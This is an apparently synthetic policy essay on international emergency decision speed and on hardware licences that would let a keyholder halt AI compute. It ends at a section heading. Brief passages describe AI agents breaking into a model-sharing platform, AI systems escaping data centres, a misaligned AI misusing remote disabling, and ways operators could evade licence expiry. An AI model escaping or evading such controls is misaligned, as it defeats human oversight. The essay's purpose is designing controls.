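# How fast international bodies decide in emergencies, and whether one could hold the keys to AI compute

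## How international bodies make emergency decisions, and how to time them

Compute authorization is a proposed way to control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through compute, the specialised chips and data centres that the largest AI models need. Under some proposals, a large cluster of chips could do a given kind of work only with permission, enforced by technical means. A keyholder is a person or body whose approval is needed for that permission. An international keyholder would sometimes have to grant, withhold or revoke permission within days or hours, perhaps while a powerful government pressed for delay. No international body holds such keys today, so evidence on whether one could act quickly enough has to come from other emergencies in which governments had to decide together: epidemics, breaches of nuclear agreements, civil wars and invasions.

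### The organs and the route of a decision

Most international organizations have the same basic structure. Member states create the organization by treaty, fund it and meet from time to time in a full assembly. Between assemblies, a governing board made up of some of the members takes the main decisions. It may be called a council, committee or board of governors. Each government on the board sends an ambassador, who speaks and votes on instructions from home. An executive head, usually called the director-general or secretary-general, leads the permanent staff, known as the secretariat.

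Boards differ in how many members must agree. Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-making in international organizations*, cite a survey of 266 organizations in 2004. It found that 44 percent used majority voting, 18 percent weighted voting, and 35 percent unanimity or consensus, which lets any single government stop a decision. In their own data on 30 organizations from 1980 to 2011, more majority voting led to more decisions in the long run, while giving more authority to independent international officials had no such effect by itself. They counted decisions but did not time them, and a board that passes hundreds of routine measures a year can still deadlock over an urgent one, so the result bears only indirectly on emergencies.

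An emergency usually passes through these organs in the same order. A warning reaches the secretariat from a government, a journalist, an inspector or the staff's own monitoring. Staff check it, often by asking the state where the trouble is. The executive head then takes the matter to the board, or acts at once if the members have delegated that power, which means letting an official or small group decide without asking the full body. The chair calls a meeting, ambassadors ask their governments for instructions, a few of them draft a text and look for support, and the board votes or agrees without a vote. Then somebody has to carry out the decision. In peacekeeping, the member states do this because the organization has no army of its own.

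Several steps can precede a UN Security Council vote on how to respond to a conflict, as Binder and Golub (2020) describe in *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council*. Any state, the General Assembly or the Secretary-General can ask the Council's fifteen members to take up a conflict. The Council's president, a role that rotates among the members every month, should then call a meeting within fourteen days, but can delay if the members seem to disagree. If the members vote on whether to put the conflict on the agenda, nine votes are enough, and the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) cannot veto the decision, though they can veto any resolution that follows.

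### Forms of political pressure

A government that dislikes where a decision is heading can put pressure on this process at nearly every step, usually without needing a formal veto. The mildest form of pressure is a request for more time. On the day Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, most Arab governments urged foreign powers to hold off and leave time for an Arab diplomatic solution, according to *Thursday, August 2, 1990*, an entry in the Institute for Palestine Studies' day-by-day chronology. Such a request is awkward to refuse because it may be sincere and even wise.

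Withholding information can delay a decision before there is anything to put to a board. A government that reports an outbreak or an accident risks losing trade and visitors, and the secretariat may have no other good source inside the country. Secretariat officials may also hold back without being asked, because they need visas, data and access from the affected state and have reason not to offend it. A Security Council president who sounds out the members and meets resistance may never call the meeting. No government then has to object in public, and the delay leaves little trace in the records.

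States can also threaten to stop cooperating. *Keep Friends Close, but Colleagues Closer*, by the political scientist Heidi Hardt (2013), describes how Cyprus held up the European Union's anti-piracy mission, Atalanta. Cyprus refused any cooperation with NATO because it has a territorial conflict with Turkey, a NATO member. Talks stopped until the EU states agreed to rely on their own equipment. Serbia made a similar threat after Kosovo declared independence in 2008, according to Michael Snyder's review of Hardt's later book in The Global Observatory. Serbia at first meant to end the Kosovo mission of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

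A large state can also offer aid, or support on an unrelated matter, in return for a vote. Binder and Golub cite scholars who argue that the permanent members win over the Council's ten elected members with such side payments, or with threats to act outside the Council. Deals take time to negotiate, and longer when the members want very different things.

Political interest can also speed up a decision. *The Speed of Aid* (Fuchs and Siewers, 2025) analysed the daily humanitarian aid decisions of 43 donor countries after natural disasters and found that donors decided faster when they had stronger strategic interests. How fast a body acts under pressure may therefore depend on who is applying the pressure and what they want.

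### Recognition, decision, implementation

To judge whether a body is slow, we need to specify when the timing starts and ends. *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (*Journal of European Public Policy*, 2024; in print 2025) proposes separately timing how long an organisation takes to recognise a crisis, decide on measures, and implement them. The model also accounts for how precise and binding the measures are. This matters for any comparison because a board can usually agree on a vague appeal to all parties much sooner than on an exact order to one of them.

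An invented case shows how much the measured time depends on the starting point. Suppose several states share a river and have set up a commission to protect it. On day 0 a chemical plant upstream begins to leak. On day 5 fishermen downstream report dead fish. On day 9 the upstream government notifies the commission. On day 16 a laboratory traces the poison to the plant, but the upstream government asks for a second test, which confirms the result on day 26. On day 29 the commission's board orders the plant to close, and it closes on day 41.

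| Starting point | Days until the board's order | Days until the plant closes |
|---|---|---|
| Leak begins (day 0) | 29 | 41 |
| First public warning (day 5) | 24 | 36 |
| Official notification (day 9) | 20 | 32 |
| First laboratory result (day 16) | 13 | 25 |
| Second laboratory result (day 26) | 3 | 15 |

The commission's critics can truthfully report a delay of 41 days, and its press office a delay of three. Strictly, decision time runs from when a body has the information it needs until it formally decides. Here that is either three or thirteen days, depending on whether the first laboratory result was enough. The upstream government gained ten days by disputing the evidence, and a researcher who starts the count at the second test will treat those days as recognition time, as if testing rather than the dispute had caused the delay. Setting the standard of evidence in advance avoids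 this problem. If the commission's treaty had said that one result from an accredited laboratory was enough, the decision time would be thirteen days, ten of them clearly due to the dispute.

Hurrying the recognition stage can also do harm. Several organizations have set up rapid response mechanisms that speed up monitoring and reaction. *Time frames*, a 2026 article on crisis expertise, argues that knowledge produced to meet a demand for timeliness differs in substance from other expertise. The risk is that the usual checks on experts' overconfidence weaken. In the river case, a second test would have been worth a ten-day wait if the first laboratory had often been wrong.

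### Hardt's seventy peace operations

Timings that can be compared across organizations are rare. Hardt produced a set of them for peace operations to explain why some organizations respond to calls for help sooner than others. She covered all seventy civilian and military operations that four regional organizations launched between 1991 and 2009, excluding fact-finding missions. For each, she measured the time from the Security Council resolution or host country's request calling for the operation to the day it began on the ground. She also interviewed fifty ambassadors to the four organizations and asked how often they talked to one another outside formal meetings.

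| Organization | Mean response (months) | Mean informal contacts per week | Formal meetings of the deciding committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | 3.84 | 6.60 | twice a month |
| Organization of American States (OAS) | 4.28 | 6.20 | twice a month |
| OSCE | 4.49 | 6.22 | once a week |
| European Union | 6.17 | 5.38 | at least twice a week |

The European Union had the most money of the four and took the longest to decide. Hardt attributes the difference in speed to informal trust between ambassadors. Size does not explain it, since the OSCE had 56 member states at the time and the EU had 27. Ambassadors who know each other well reveal how far their governments would really go, and they can float a compromise off the record. Ambassadors reported that about half the time, their first telephone call after a crisis went to a fellow ambassador they trusted rather than to their own capital.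 Ninety-one percent said that friendships with other ambassadors mattered significantly in their decisions, and 85 percent said that their most important negotiations took place informally. EU ambassadors, by contrast, sat in formal meetings every other day on average and had little wish to socialize with each other in the evening.

The Atalanta dispute ended when a Cypriot representative and a friend from an Eastern European delegation worked out the compromise. According to Snyder, the Serbian ambassador had made friends at a regular lunch for the OSCE's women ambassadors, and she pushed back against her own government until it supported the Kosovo mission.

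These accounts are good evidence that trust helps ambassadors reach agreement, but weaker evidence that it explains the gap between the EU and the other organizations. The 91 and 85 percent figures pool answers from all four organizations, so they cannot explain a difference among them. The measure that does differ, informal contact, differs by about one conversation a week. Hardt held her interviews in the spring of 2009, while the operations go back to 1991. Four organizations are also a very small sample for establishing a cause.

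The gap is also uncertain. Hardt reports that the EU's mean differs from that of the others at a significance level of .08, meaning that if there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. The usual cut-off in social science is 5%. The book counts 61 operations and the article counts 70, though the averages barely change. Snyder adds that Hardt did not control for the type of mission. A board will send a few civilian advisers more readily than an armed force, so an organization that took on more armed missions would look slow however friendly its ambassadors were. Snyder also objects that Hardt assumes that speed is good, when a battalion that arrives in record time without enough rifles may be worse than one that arrives later but can do its job.

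For a compute keyholder, the largest problem with Hardt's figures is that they run until an operation starts on the ground, so they combine the time ambassadors spent agreeing with the time it took to find people and move them. The second part can be long. The United Nations keeps a register of units that states have promised for peacekeeping, and even those at the highest level of readiness have 60 days to deploy after a request. Lundgren, Oksamytna and Coleman (2021), in *Only as fast as its troop contributors*, timed deployment separately for 28 UN missions between 1991 and 2015, counting from the day the Security Council established each mission. Countries that relied more on UN payments for their soldiers sent them sooner, as did countries that were receiving refugees from the conflict. Countries whose parliaments had to approve the deployment took longer.

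Hardt's averages therefore don't show how long the ambassadors deliberated. An EU average of six months could reflect a quick agreement and slow logistics, or the reverse. Where an approval takes effect through an electronic signature, implementation might take seconds, and a forecast of "four to six months" based on peacekeeping would be far too long.

### Kuwait and other fast decisions

International bodies can decide within hours. Iraqi troops entered Kuwait at about 6.30 p.m. New York time on 1 August 1990. Kuwait and the United States asked for an emergency Security Council meeting, which the Council's president set for 4.45 the next morning. The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Thirty-Second Meeting* (1990) shows that nine members had a draft resolution ready, that the representatives of Kuwait and Iraq spoke, and that the Council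 adopted the resolution by fourteen votes to none before the meeting closed at 6.05 a.m. The formal decision took about eleven and a half hours from the border crossing, including the time needed to recognise the emergency.

Yemen, the fifteenth member, did not vote because its ambassador had received no instructions from the capital. The Council could still act, because its rules required only nine votes and no veto. Under a unanimity rule that required every member to vote, the missing instructions would have held up the decision, even though nobody meant to obstruct it.

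Carrying out the decision took much longer than making it. On 6 August, in the successor to *Resolution 660 (1990)*, the UN Security Council noted with concern that Iraq had not complied. Iraqi troops left Kuwait only in February 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven them out. In the three-stage model, recognition and decision together took hours, and implementation took nearly seven months.

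Kuwait is an extreme case, but international bodies have responded within days to other crises too. In March 2008 the Colombian army raided a rebel base inside Ecuador. Within four days the permanent council of the OAS, on which every member has a veto, agreed to send a commission to investigate, with the consent of both Colombia and Ecuador. Hardt credits the existing trust among the ambassadors. It also helped that both governments said from the start that they wanted a diplomatic solution, and that an inquiry commits members to little. Hardt's OAS average excludes this agreement because she left fact-finding missions out of her seventy operations. By Binder and Golub's count, the Security Council held a formal meeting on Libya in 2011 six days after the uprising there became an armed conflict.

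The Council moved fast over Kuwait in unusually good conditions. The invasion was in plain view, the invader had no seat on the Council, and no permanent member took its side; the Soviet Union and China both voted in favour. Civil conflicts in which permanent members have a stake tend to reach the Council later, if at all. Binder and Golub followed 276 episodes of civil conflict from 1990 to the end of 2016 and recorded when, if ever, each one first came before a formal meeting of the Council. They then estimated what affected the chance that a conflict still off the agenda would get onto it at any given moment. That chance was about 70 percent lower when more than one permanent member had an alliance with the country in conflict, and 80 percent lower when a permanent member shared a border with it. Large arms sales by permanent members had a similar effect. Conflicts with more civilian deaths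 tended to come before the Council sooner.

The permanent members have no veto at this stage, and nine votes are enough to open a case, yet conflicts close to a permanent member's interests waited longer or never arrived. Some of this may reflect realism, since there is little point in opening a debate that will end in a veto. Either way, powerful states still influenced when a case opened, even without a formal right to block it. Anyone writing rules for a compute keyholder would face the same difficulty.

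### Why famous delays are a biased sample

People mostly remember the slow cases. The World Health Organization (WHO) received official notice of Ebola in Guinea in March 2014 but declared an international emergency only in early August (Busby, Grépin and Youde 2016, *Ebola*). Such delays become famous because a disaster followed and drew inquiries, journalists and scholars. Timely decisions that prevent a disaster, and late ones that happen to do no harm, leave much less to write about.

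An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a body faces a hundred emergencies and decides ninety in time and ten too late. Eight of the ten late decisions end in disaster, and so do two of the ninety timely ones, through bad luck. Each disaster leads to an inquiry. Someone who reads all ten inquiries will find that the body was late in eight and may conclude that it is late 80 percent of the time, when the true figure is 10 percent. Hindsight adds to the distortion, because investigators know which of the many warnings on file turned out to be real.

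Lists of decision times also make international bodies look faster than they are, because they leave out the many emergencies on which a body never decided. In Binder and Golub's data, just under 30 percent of the conflict episodes reached the Security Council's agenda. The average wait was a little over three years, and even that is too low, because the count stops at the end of the data for conflicts that were still waiting. A sample of only Libya, or only the conflicts the Council took up, would leave out most of the waiting.

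Choosing the cases before looking at how they turned out avoids both distortions. Binder and Golub included every civil conflict that passed 25 deaths in a year, even those that never grew into full-scale wars, because they reasoned that dropping them would lose information and bias the sample with hindsight. When there are too few cases for statistics, comparing a matched pair is a partial substitute. In *The Art of Collective Response in Global Health Governance*, Koenig compares Ebola with the respiratory disease SARS in 2003. Both epidemics fell into the same phase of the WHO's classification and should have prompted comparable containment efforts, yet the collective response to SARS was effective and the Ebola crisis dragged on. The comparison rules out the claim that the WHO is always slow, but two epidemics eleven years apart differ in too many ways to show why the outcomes differed.

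Fast cases need the same caution. Kuwait is included here because the Security Council acted quickly, and no member with a veto wanted it to wait. The case shows that a body of fifteen governments can pass a resolution overnight. A keyholder's hardest cases would be those in which a powerful state wanted delay. The useful evidence for those comes from every occasion when a powerful state wanted delay, including those when the body still decided in time.

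## What a compute keyholder would decide, and by when

A compute keyholder could take two weeks to decide on a training run that has not started, but perhaps only an hour to decide on a system that is already doing damage. Those deadlines must be clear before past emergencies can show whether an international body would be fast enough. The hardware matters as much as the politics, because in the best-developed designs for compute authorization, the keyholder cannot switch a chip off. It can only stop renewing the chip's permission to run and wait for the current permission to expire.

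### How a licence stops a chip

A licence in this sense is a short digital message that lets a chip do a limited amount of work. The keyholder signs it with a secret key. The chip holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each chip. The exchange has five steps:

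1. Each circuit generates a random number that it uses only once.
2. The chip's owner sends the number to the keyholder.
3. If the keyholder approves, it signs a licence valid for that number alone, so nobody can reuse an old licence.
4. The circuit checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to a stored allowance.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the circuit stops doing its small share of the chip's ordinary work, such as routing data.

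An attacker would have to bypass most of the circuits without breaking the chip. Petrie estimates that ten thousand circuits would cover about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

Petrie chose expiry because no "off" signal can reliably reach a chip that somebody has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. A stolen chip stops by itself when its allowance runs out. The drawback is that every refusal takes effect only at the end of the current licence period, the time an authorization lasts before its holder must renew it.

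Petrie's allowance is measured in operations, as are the licences in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). A "24-hour licence" would therefore cover enough operations for 24 hours at full speed. An operator who expects a refusal could leave the chips idle and save the remaining operations for later. The refusal would still limit how many more operations the chips could run, but it would not determine when they stop unless the chips also had a clock.

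Under k-of-n approval, at least k of the n keyholders must sign before a licence takes effect. With three of five, three signatures release a licence and three refusals block it. A low k makes licences fast to grant and hard to withhold. If one signature is enough, stopping a cluster takes a refusal from every keyholder. A high k does the reverse, and if everyone must sign, each keyholder has a veto. Petrie recommends shared signing for a different reason, that a thief who steals one key cannot use it alone. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) treats whoever holds the signing key as the real authority in any such scheme, whatever the organization chart looks like.

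A licence can also limit what a cluster may run, usually by capping the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps in training. Another option is to limit the speed of the network between chips. With the methods of 2025, training a large model needs far more traffic between chips than inference (running a finished model), so a cluster with slow connections can do inference but not large-scale training. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes slowing chips by degrees, because most earlier proposals only allow for switching them on or off.

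None of these limits can show what a chip's work is for, so someone outside the chip still has to judge that. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that malicious use often depends on what somebody does with a result, and that the computation itself may look ordinary.

### From a "start switch" to a draft treaty

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, brought most of these ideas together. They described chip licences that a regulator would renew periodically, and a metaphorical "start switch" for risky training runs that would work only if several parties signed. An international body was one possible holder. Their precedent was the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that takes more than one authorized person to open. They called technical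 enforcement of this kind highly speculative and thought shared control might be justified only in extreme scenarios. They also noted that shared control stops any one actor from going ahead alone but gives great power to everyone with a veto.

In separate work on treaties, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The two lines of work then converged. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) argued that many existing chips could support licences within a year through a firmware update, a change to the chip's built-in software. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presented such licences as a way for governments or international bodies to impose a pause by refusing to renew them.

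Aarne and Petrie worked out how rival states could share control of AI chips. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would add a second processor to each chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, to enforce an agreed set of rules. Every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states, would have to sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules would expire, perhaps after one to three months, and the chip would then lock down unless its owner had installed the next version. Aarne and Petrie recognized that any one approver could refuse to sign and hold up the world's AI chips until it got what it wanted. They therefore suggested letting a majority of approvers extend the existing rules, so that chips could keep running when states failed to agree on new ones.

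The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A technical body could order a pause if monitoring detected worrying behaviour. Its director-general could change the limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the Executive Council's approval. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and each could veto any decision of the technical body.

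The draft sets several other time limits. A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's call for an inspection. A state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. Scher and colleagues shortened the five-day limit from the ten days in the Chemical Weapons Convention and say it may need to be shorter still. The inspectors who approve training runs have no deadline, so either country could delay a run indefinitely without formally refusing it.

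### What exists in December 2026

No international body can grant or withhold the use of AI chips, and the chips that would enforce such decisions are not ready. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the tools for a halt by technical readiness. They rated data-centre controls "high", meaning there are no technological hurdles, and on-chip controls "low", the grade for tools without even a working prototype. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature.

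Scher and colleagues estimate that chips able to resist tampering by a capable state are two to five years away, though less secure versions could take only months. Even then, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes, older chips would keep running for years with limited guarantees or none. A keyholder created soon would therefore have to act mainly through the buildings that house the chips, using inspectors, network equipment and the power supply. These methods are cruder than a signed licence but can be faster, because nobody has to wait for a licence to expire.

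The Manchester Compact, which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20, is the nearest thing to a current negotiation. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

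The prime minister also announced a Cabinet committee on AI within the British government, but the announcement mentions no new international organization, no licensing and no power over compute. The phrase "step in" comes closest, but the text does not say who would do so. If states agreed to the compact, faster incident reports could help a future keyholder learn of trouble sooner. The British government wants this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs the United States and China to take part.

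### The time budget

Suppose that a dangerous activity starts at hour 0 and would cause serious harm at hour H. Someone detects it after D hours, the keyholders take d hours to decide, and their decision takes E hours to stop the chips. The intervention works only if

D + d + E < H.

A body therefore has at most H − D − E to decide. If detection and execution take up all of H, even an instant decision comes too late.

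*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) spells out the assumptions behind an off switch: that people can spot the danger in time, locate it in machines they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard. The first two conditions fall under D and E, which changing the voting rules will not shorten.

For training, the cluster's speed gives a rough value of H. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, on realistic but optimistic assumptions. Twice as many chips would take half the time, if they stayed equally efficient.

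| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

Real runs take longer because large clusters lose some efficiency and developers stop to fix faults. A single figure for the length of a training run would mislead a treaty drafter, because the same forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP takes a little over a day on one cluster and less than three hours on another.

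Once an unauthorized run has produced a model, somebody can copy it to other machines, which the keyholder of the original cluster doesn't control. The end of such a run is therefore a sensible place to set H, even though the harm might come months later or never.

### What the licence period adds

When chips stop only because a licence has run out, E depends on the licence period, L. Suppose a cluster has 24-hour licences and the keyholders decide six hours after an alarm to refuse all further renewals. Renewals that fall due during those six hours still go through. If the alarm comes at a random point in the renewal cycle, the licence in force at the refusal has between 0 and 24 hours left, or 12 on average, so the chips stop between 6 and 30 hours after the alarm, or 18 on average. In general, if the decision takes d hours, the chips stop between d and d + L hours after the alarm, or d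 + L/2 on average.

Shortening the licences would help more than deciding faster. If the keyholders decided in one hour instead of six, the worst case would fall from 30 hours to 25. If they still took six hours but the licences lasted only six hours, it would fall to 12.

If a cluster of 10,000 chips starts a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP, H is 28 hours. With 24-hour licences, the keyholders have four hours to detect the run and decide if they want to be certain of stopping it. If detection alone takes longer than that, even an immediate decision will stop the run only if the licences happen to expire in time.

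Very short licences would solve this problem, but the chips would then depend on an unbroken supply of signatures. If a cluster renews its licence only at the last moment, a network fault that cuts it off from its keyholders for six hours has a 6/L chance of stopping the chips, where L is the licence length in hours. The chance is 100 percent if L is six or less.

| Licence period | Average stop after alarm (d = 6) | Latest stop after alarm | Chance that a six-hour fault stops the cluster | Renewals per year |
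|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6.5 hours | 7 hours | 100% | 8,760 |
| 6 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours | 100% | 1,460 |
| 24 hours | 18 hours | 30 hours | 25% | 365 |
| 3 days | 42 hours | 78 hours | 8% | 122 |
| 7 days | 90 hours | 174 hours | 4% | 52 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 1% | 12 |

Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection, by satellite if necessary, or to carry the licences to the site on a storage device. He leaves the exact period open. One of his calculations assumes two licences a day, while a variant of his circuit without cryptography would have its licence renewed monthly.

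Renewing early makes a cluster more reliable but slower to stop. If operators top up to 24 hours whenever 12 hours remain, a fault shorter than 12 hours doesn't interrupt the cluster. But when the keyholder refuses to renew, the licence still has between 12 and 24 hours left, so the cluster stops on average 24 hours after the alarm instead of 18. Stored licences have the same effect. A cluster with a week's supply in reserve effectively has a licence period of a week, however short each licence is.

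With short licences, an attacker could also shut down a country's AI services without touching the chips, by jamming the connection to the keyholders or destroying the signing keys. Sastry and colleagues warned that criminals or a misaligned AI system might misuse a remote disabling mechanism in this way. Each renewal also needs enough keyholders to respond, which is harder to ensure when renewals happen several times a day.

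One compromise is to set different licence periods for different uses. Aarne and Petrie suggest stricter control over chips used for AI research and development than over those that run existing models for the public. A training cluster that stops by mistake can usually resume from its last saved copy of the model, but a cluster that serves hospitals needs a longer licence and network limits that keep it from training large models.

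### Five decisions and their deadlines

The deadlines in this table follow from the time budget and from comparable limits in other rules. No treaty contains them, and better data on real incidents could change them.

| Decision | The clock starts with | Deadline | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a planned training run | A complete application | 14 days | First licence |
| Renew a running licence | The renewal request | 6 hours, for a 24-hour licence | Next licence |
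| Suspend on suspicion | The alarm | 6 hours | No renewal, or shutdown at the site |
| Halt in an emergency | The alarm | 1 hour | Shutdown at the site |
| Grant urgent access for defence | The request | 2 hours | Reserve licence, then a full one |

**A planned run** can wait, because nothing dangerous happens before it starts. The reviewers need the time because, under the draft by Scher and colleagues, they would receive all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Fourteen days matches the notice that the same draft requires before anyone moves AI chips, and a developer can apply while still preparing the run. Two weeks would be too long for a small run that lasts a day, so the keyholder would do better to approve whole classes of routine work in advance. Care also matters most in this decision, because *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that containing dangerous capabilities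 after training may be prohibitively hard, and that avoiding such training would cost far less.

**Renewal** is a different kind of task because of its volume. A thousand clusters with 24-hour licences would generate 365,000 renewals a year, too many for a board of ambassadors to debate. Software would have to sign them automatically unless somebody with the authority to object had done so. The six-hour deadline leaves time to deal with faults. An operator who applies with 12 hours left and gets an answer within six still has at least six hours to obtain the licence by another route.

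**Suspension on suspicion** has to come before the facts are clear and before the accused state has explained itself. Scher and colleagues allow five days for that explanation, long enough for a cluster of 100,000 chips to perform 43 times the FLOP of the run they would ban. Six hours is enough to wake the people on duty, check the instruments for a false reading and telephone the operator.

A mistaken suspension is expensive but bearable. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, so a cluster of 100,000 chips costs about $3.1 billion. Spread over four years, that is about $2 million for each idle day, not counting staff and lost customers. If the suspected harm would cost $1 billion, a one-day suspension is worth its hardware cost whenever the suspicion has more than about a 0.2 percent chance of being right. States could exploit such a low bar to harass their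 rivals, which is a reason to limit how long a suspension can last without another vote.

**An emergency halt** is for cases that cannot wait six hours, such as an unauthorized run on a very large cluster or a cyberattack in progress. On 100,000 chips, H for the banned run is 2.8 hours. If detection takes one hour and the decision another, 48 minutes remain to stop the machines. Expiring licences can't stop a run that quickly unless they last only minutes. The halt has to be carried out at the data centre by someone who is already there. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors be able to reach every large cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, which would be far too late.

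Barnett and colleagues think a shutdown is technically straightforward while the AI system stays inside data centres, but they are unsure that anyone could stop it once it has spread to personal computers. H therefore ends when the system escapes, even if the worst damage comes later, so the keyholder must decide on partial evidence. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and the independent evaluator METR published its investigation in August. A keyholder who waited for an account of that quality would act weeks too late.

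A one-hour limit may be stricter than necessary. Aarne and Petrie (2025) thought it implausible that a state could break the rules and gain a decisive advantage over its rivals within hours. But they were writing about the balance of power between states, and a cyberattack can do serious damage without changing that balance.

**Urgent access for defence** is a case where the keyholder could do harm by withholding compute, whereas the usual risk lies in allowing its use. A government under cyberattack may need a large amount of compute to find the weaknesses in its own systems before the attacker does. When an attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, the prime minister said that its speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools. A bill before the British parliament would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That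 may be quick enough for a regulator, but a defender who waited that long for compute would lose a day in the search for weaknesses.

The keyholder could sign a small reserve licence in advance, which the defenders could use at once while their full request is being reviewed. Scher and colleagues have a similar rule for moving chips in an emergency, under which the owner acts first and notifies the authorities as soon as practicable. Allowing two hours for the full request gives the keyholder time to confirm that the attack is real.

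The obvious abuse is to claim that a forbidden training run is for defence. A cap on FLOP and slow connections between the chips would prevent most of that, and defenders could still do much of their work with existing models. A mistaken grant would then do little damage, so the keyholder could approve requests quickly. It would also need to refuse quickly when an alarm sounds at a training cluster, so a single value of k is unlikely to suit both decisions.

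## Emergencies declared by one official: the World Health Organization

The director-general of the WHO can declare an international health emergency without a vote by any government. The International Health Regulations (IHR), which governments rewrote in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, grant this power and bind 197 states. Under the same legal power, one director-general took 138 days to declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa in 2014, and another took about two days over Ebola in Congo and Uganda in 2026.

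### Article 12

An event is a public health emergency of international concern, or PHEIC, if it is extraordinary, risks spreading disease to other states, and may require a coordinated international response. Article 12 of the regulations leaves that judgement to the director-general, who must consider five things: information from the affected state, a standard flow chart for assessing outbreaks, the advice of an Emergency Committee, the scientific evidence, and the risks involved. Those risks include interference with international traffic, so the director-general may give some weight to disruption to travel and trade.

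The director-general first forms a preliminary view that an emergency is under way and consults the affected state. If the state agrees, the director-general asks the Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts, what to recommend to governments. If the state and the director-general still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency. The director-general makes the final decision either way.

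Several rules make it hard for the affected state to stall. The director-general picks the committee's members from a standing roster and can convene them by video. One member should be an expert nominated by the affected state, and the state may present its case, but it may not ask for a postponement to do so. In 2026 the committee met two days after the declaration. At that pace, an objecting state could hold up a decision for about four days, with 48 hours for consultation and two days to assemble the experts.

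However, the 48 hours start only when the director-general consults the state, and no rule sets a deadline for that consultation. The director-general also depends on the state for information. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible emergency, and must reply within 24 hours if the WHO asks about reports from other sources. The WHO must ask the government to confirm such reports before acting on them, and the regulations contain no penalty for a late or evasive answer.

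A declaration has little direct legal force. It allows the director-general to issue temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers at airports, which lapse after three months unless renewed and which governments are free to ignore. The declaration mainly serves to attract attention, money and staff. A compute keyholder's refusal, however, would stop chips from running, so an official with that power would have more to fear from a mistake, and governments would have more reason to pressure that official.

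### What the 2024 amendments changed

Member states amended the regulations on 1 June 2024, and the changes took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. The best-known change is a new highest level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". This is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that has done, or is at high risk of doing, each of three things: spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid international action involving the whole of government. The director-general first decides whether there is a PHEIC and then, by the same procedure, whether it is also a pandemic emergency.

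The amendments give the WHO no new powers, according to the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organization of developing countries. They do strengthen some existing duties. Under the old text, if a state declined the WHO's offer of help and the risk was serious enough, the WHO "may" share what it knew with other governments. The amendments changed "may" to "should".

Negotiators also considered an "early action alert" for events that fall short of a PHEIC, according to Devex's *Will new global health rules help make the world safer*. Supporters wanted a way to warn governments sooner, but a review committee had cautioned that an intermediate level would not stop governments from ignoring the WHO's advice. Member states rejected the proposal and added only a level above the PHEIC, so the director-general still faces a yes-or-no choice early in an outbreak, when the evidence is weakest.

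Eleven states, including the United States, Germany and Brazil, rejected the amendments. Seven did so because their parliaments had to approve new obligations first. The legal effect of a pandemic emergency in those countries is unclear.

### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

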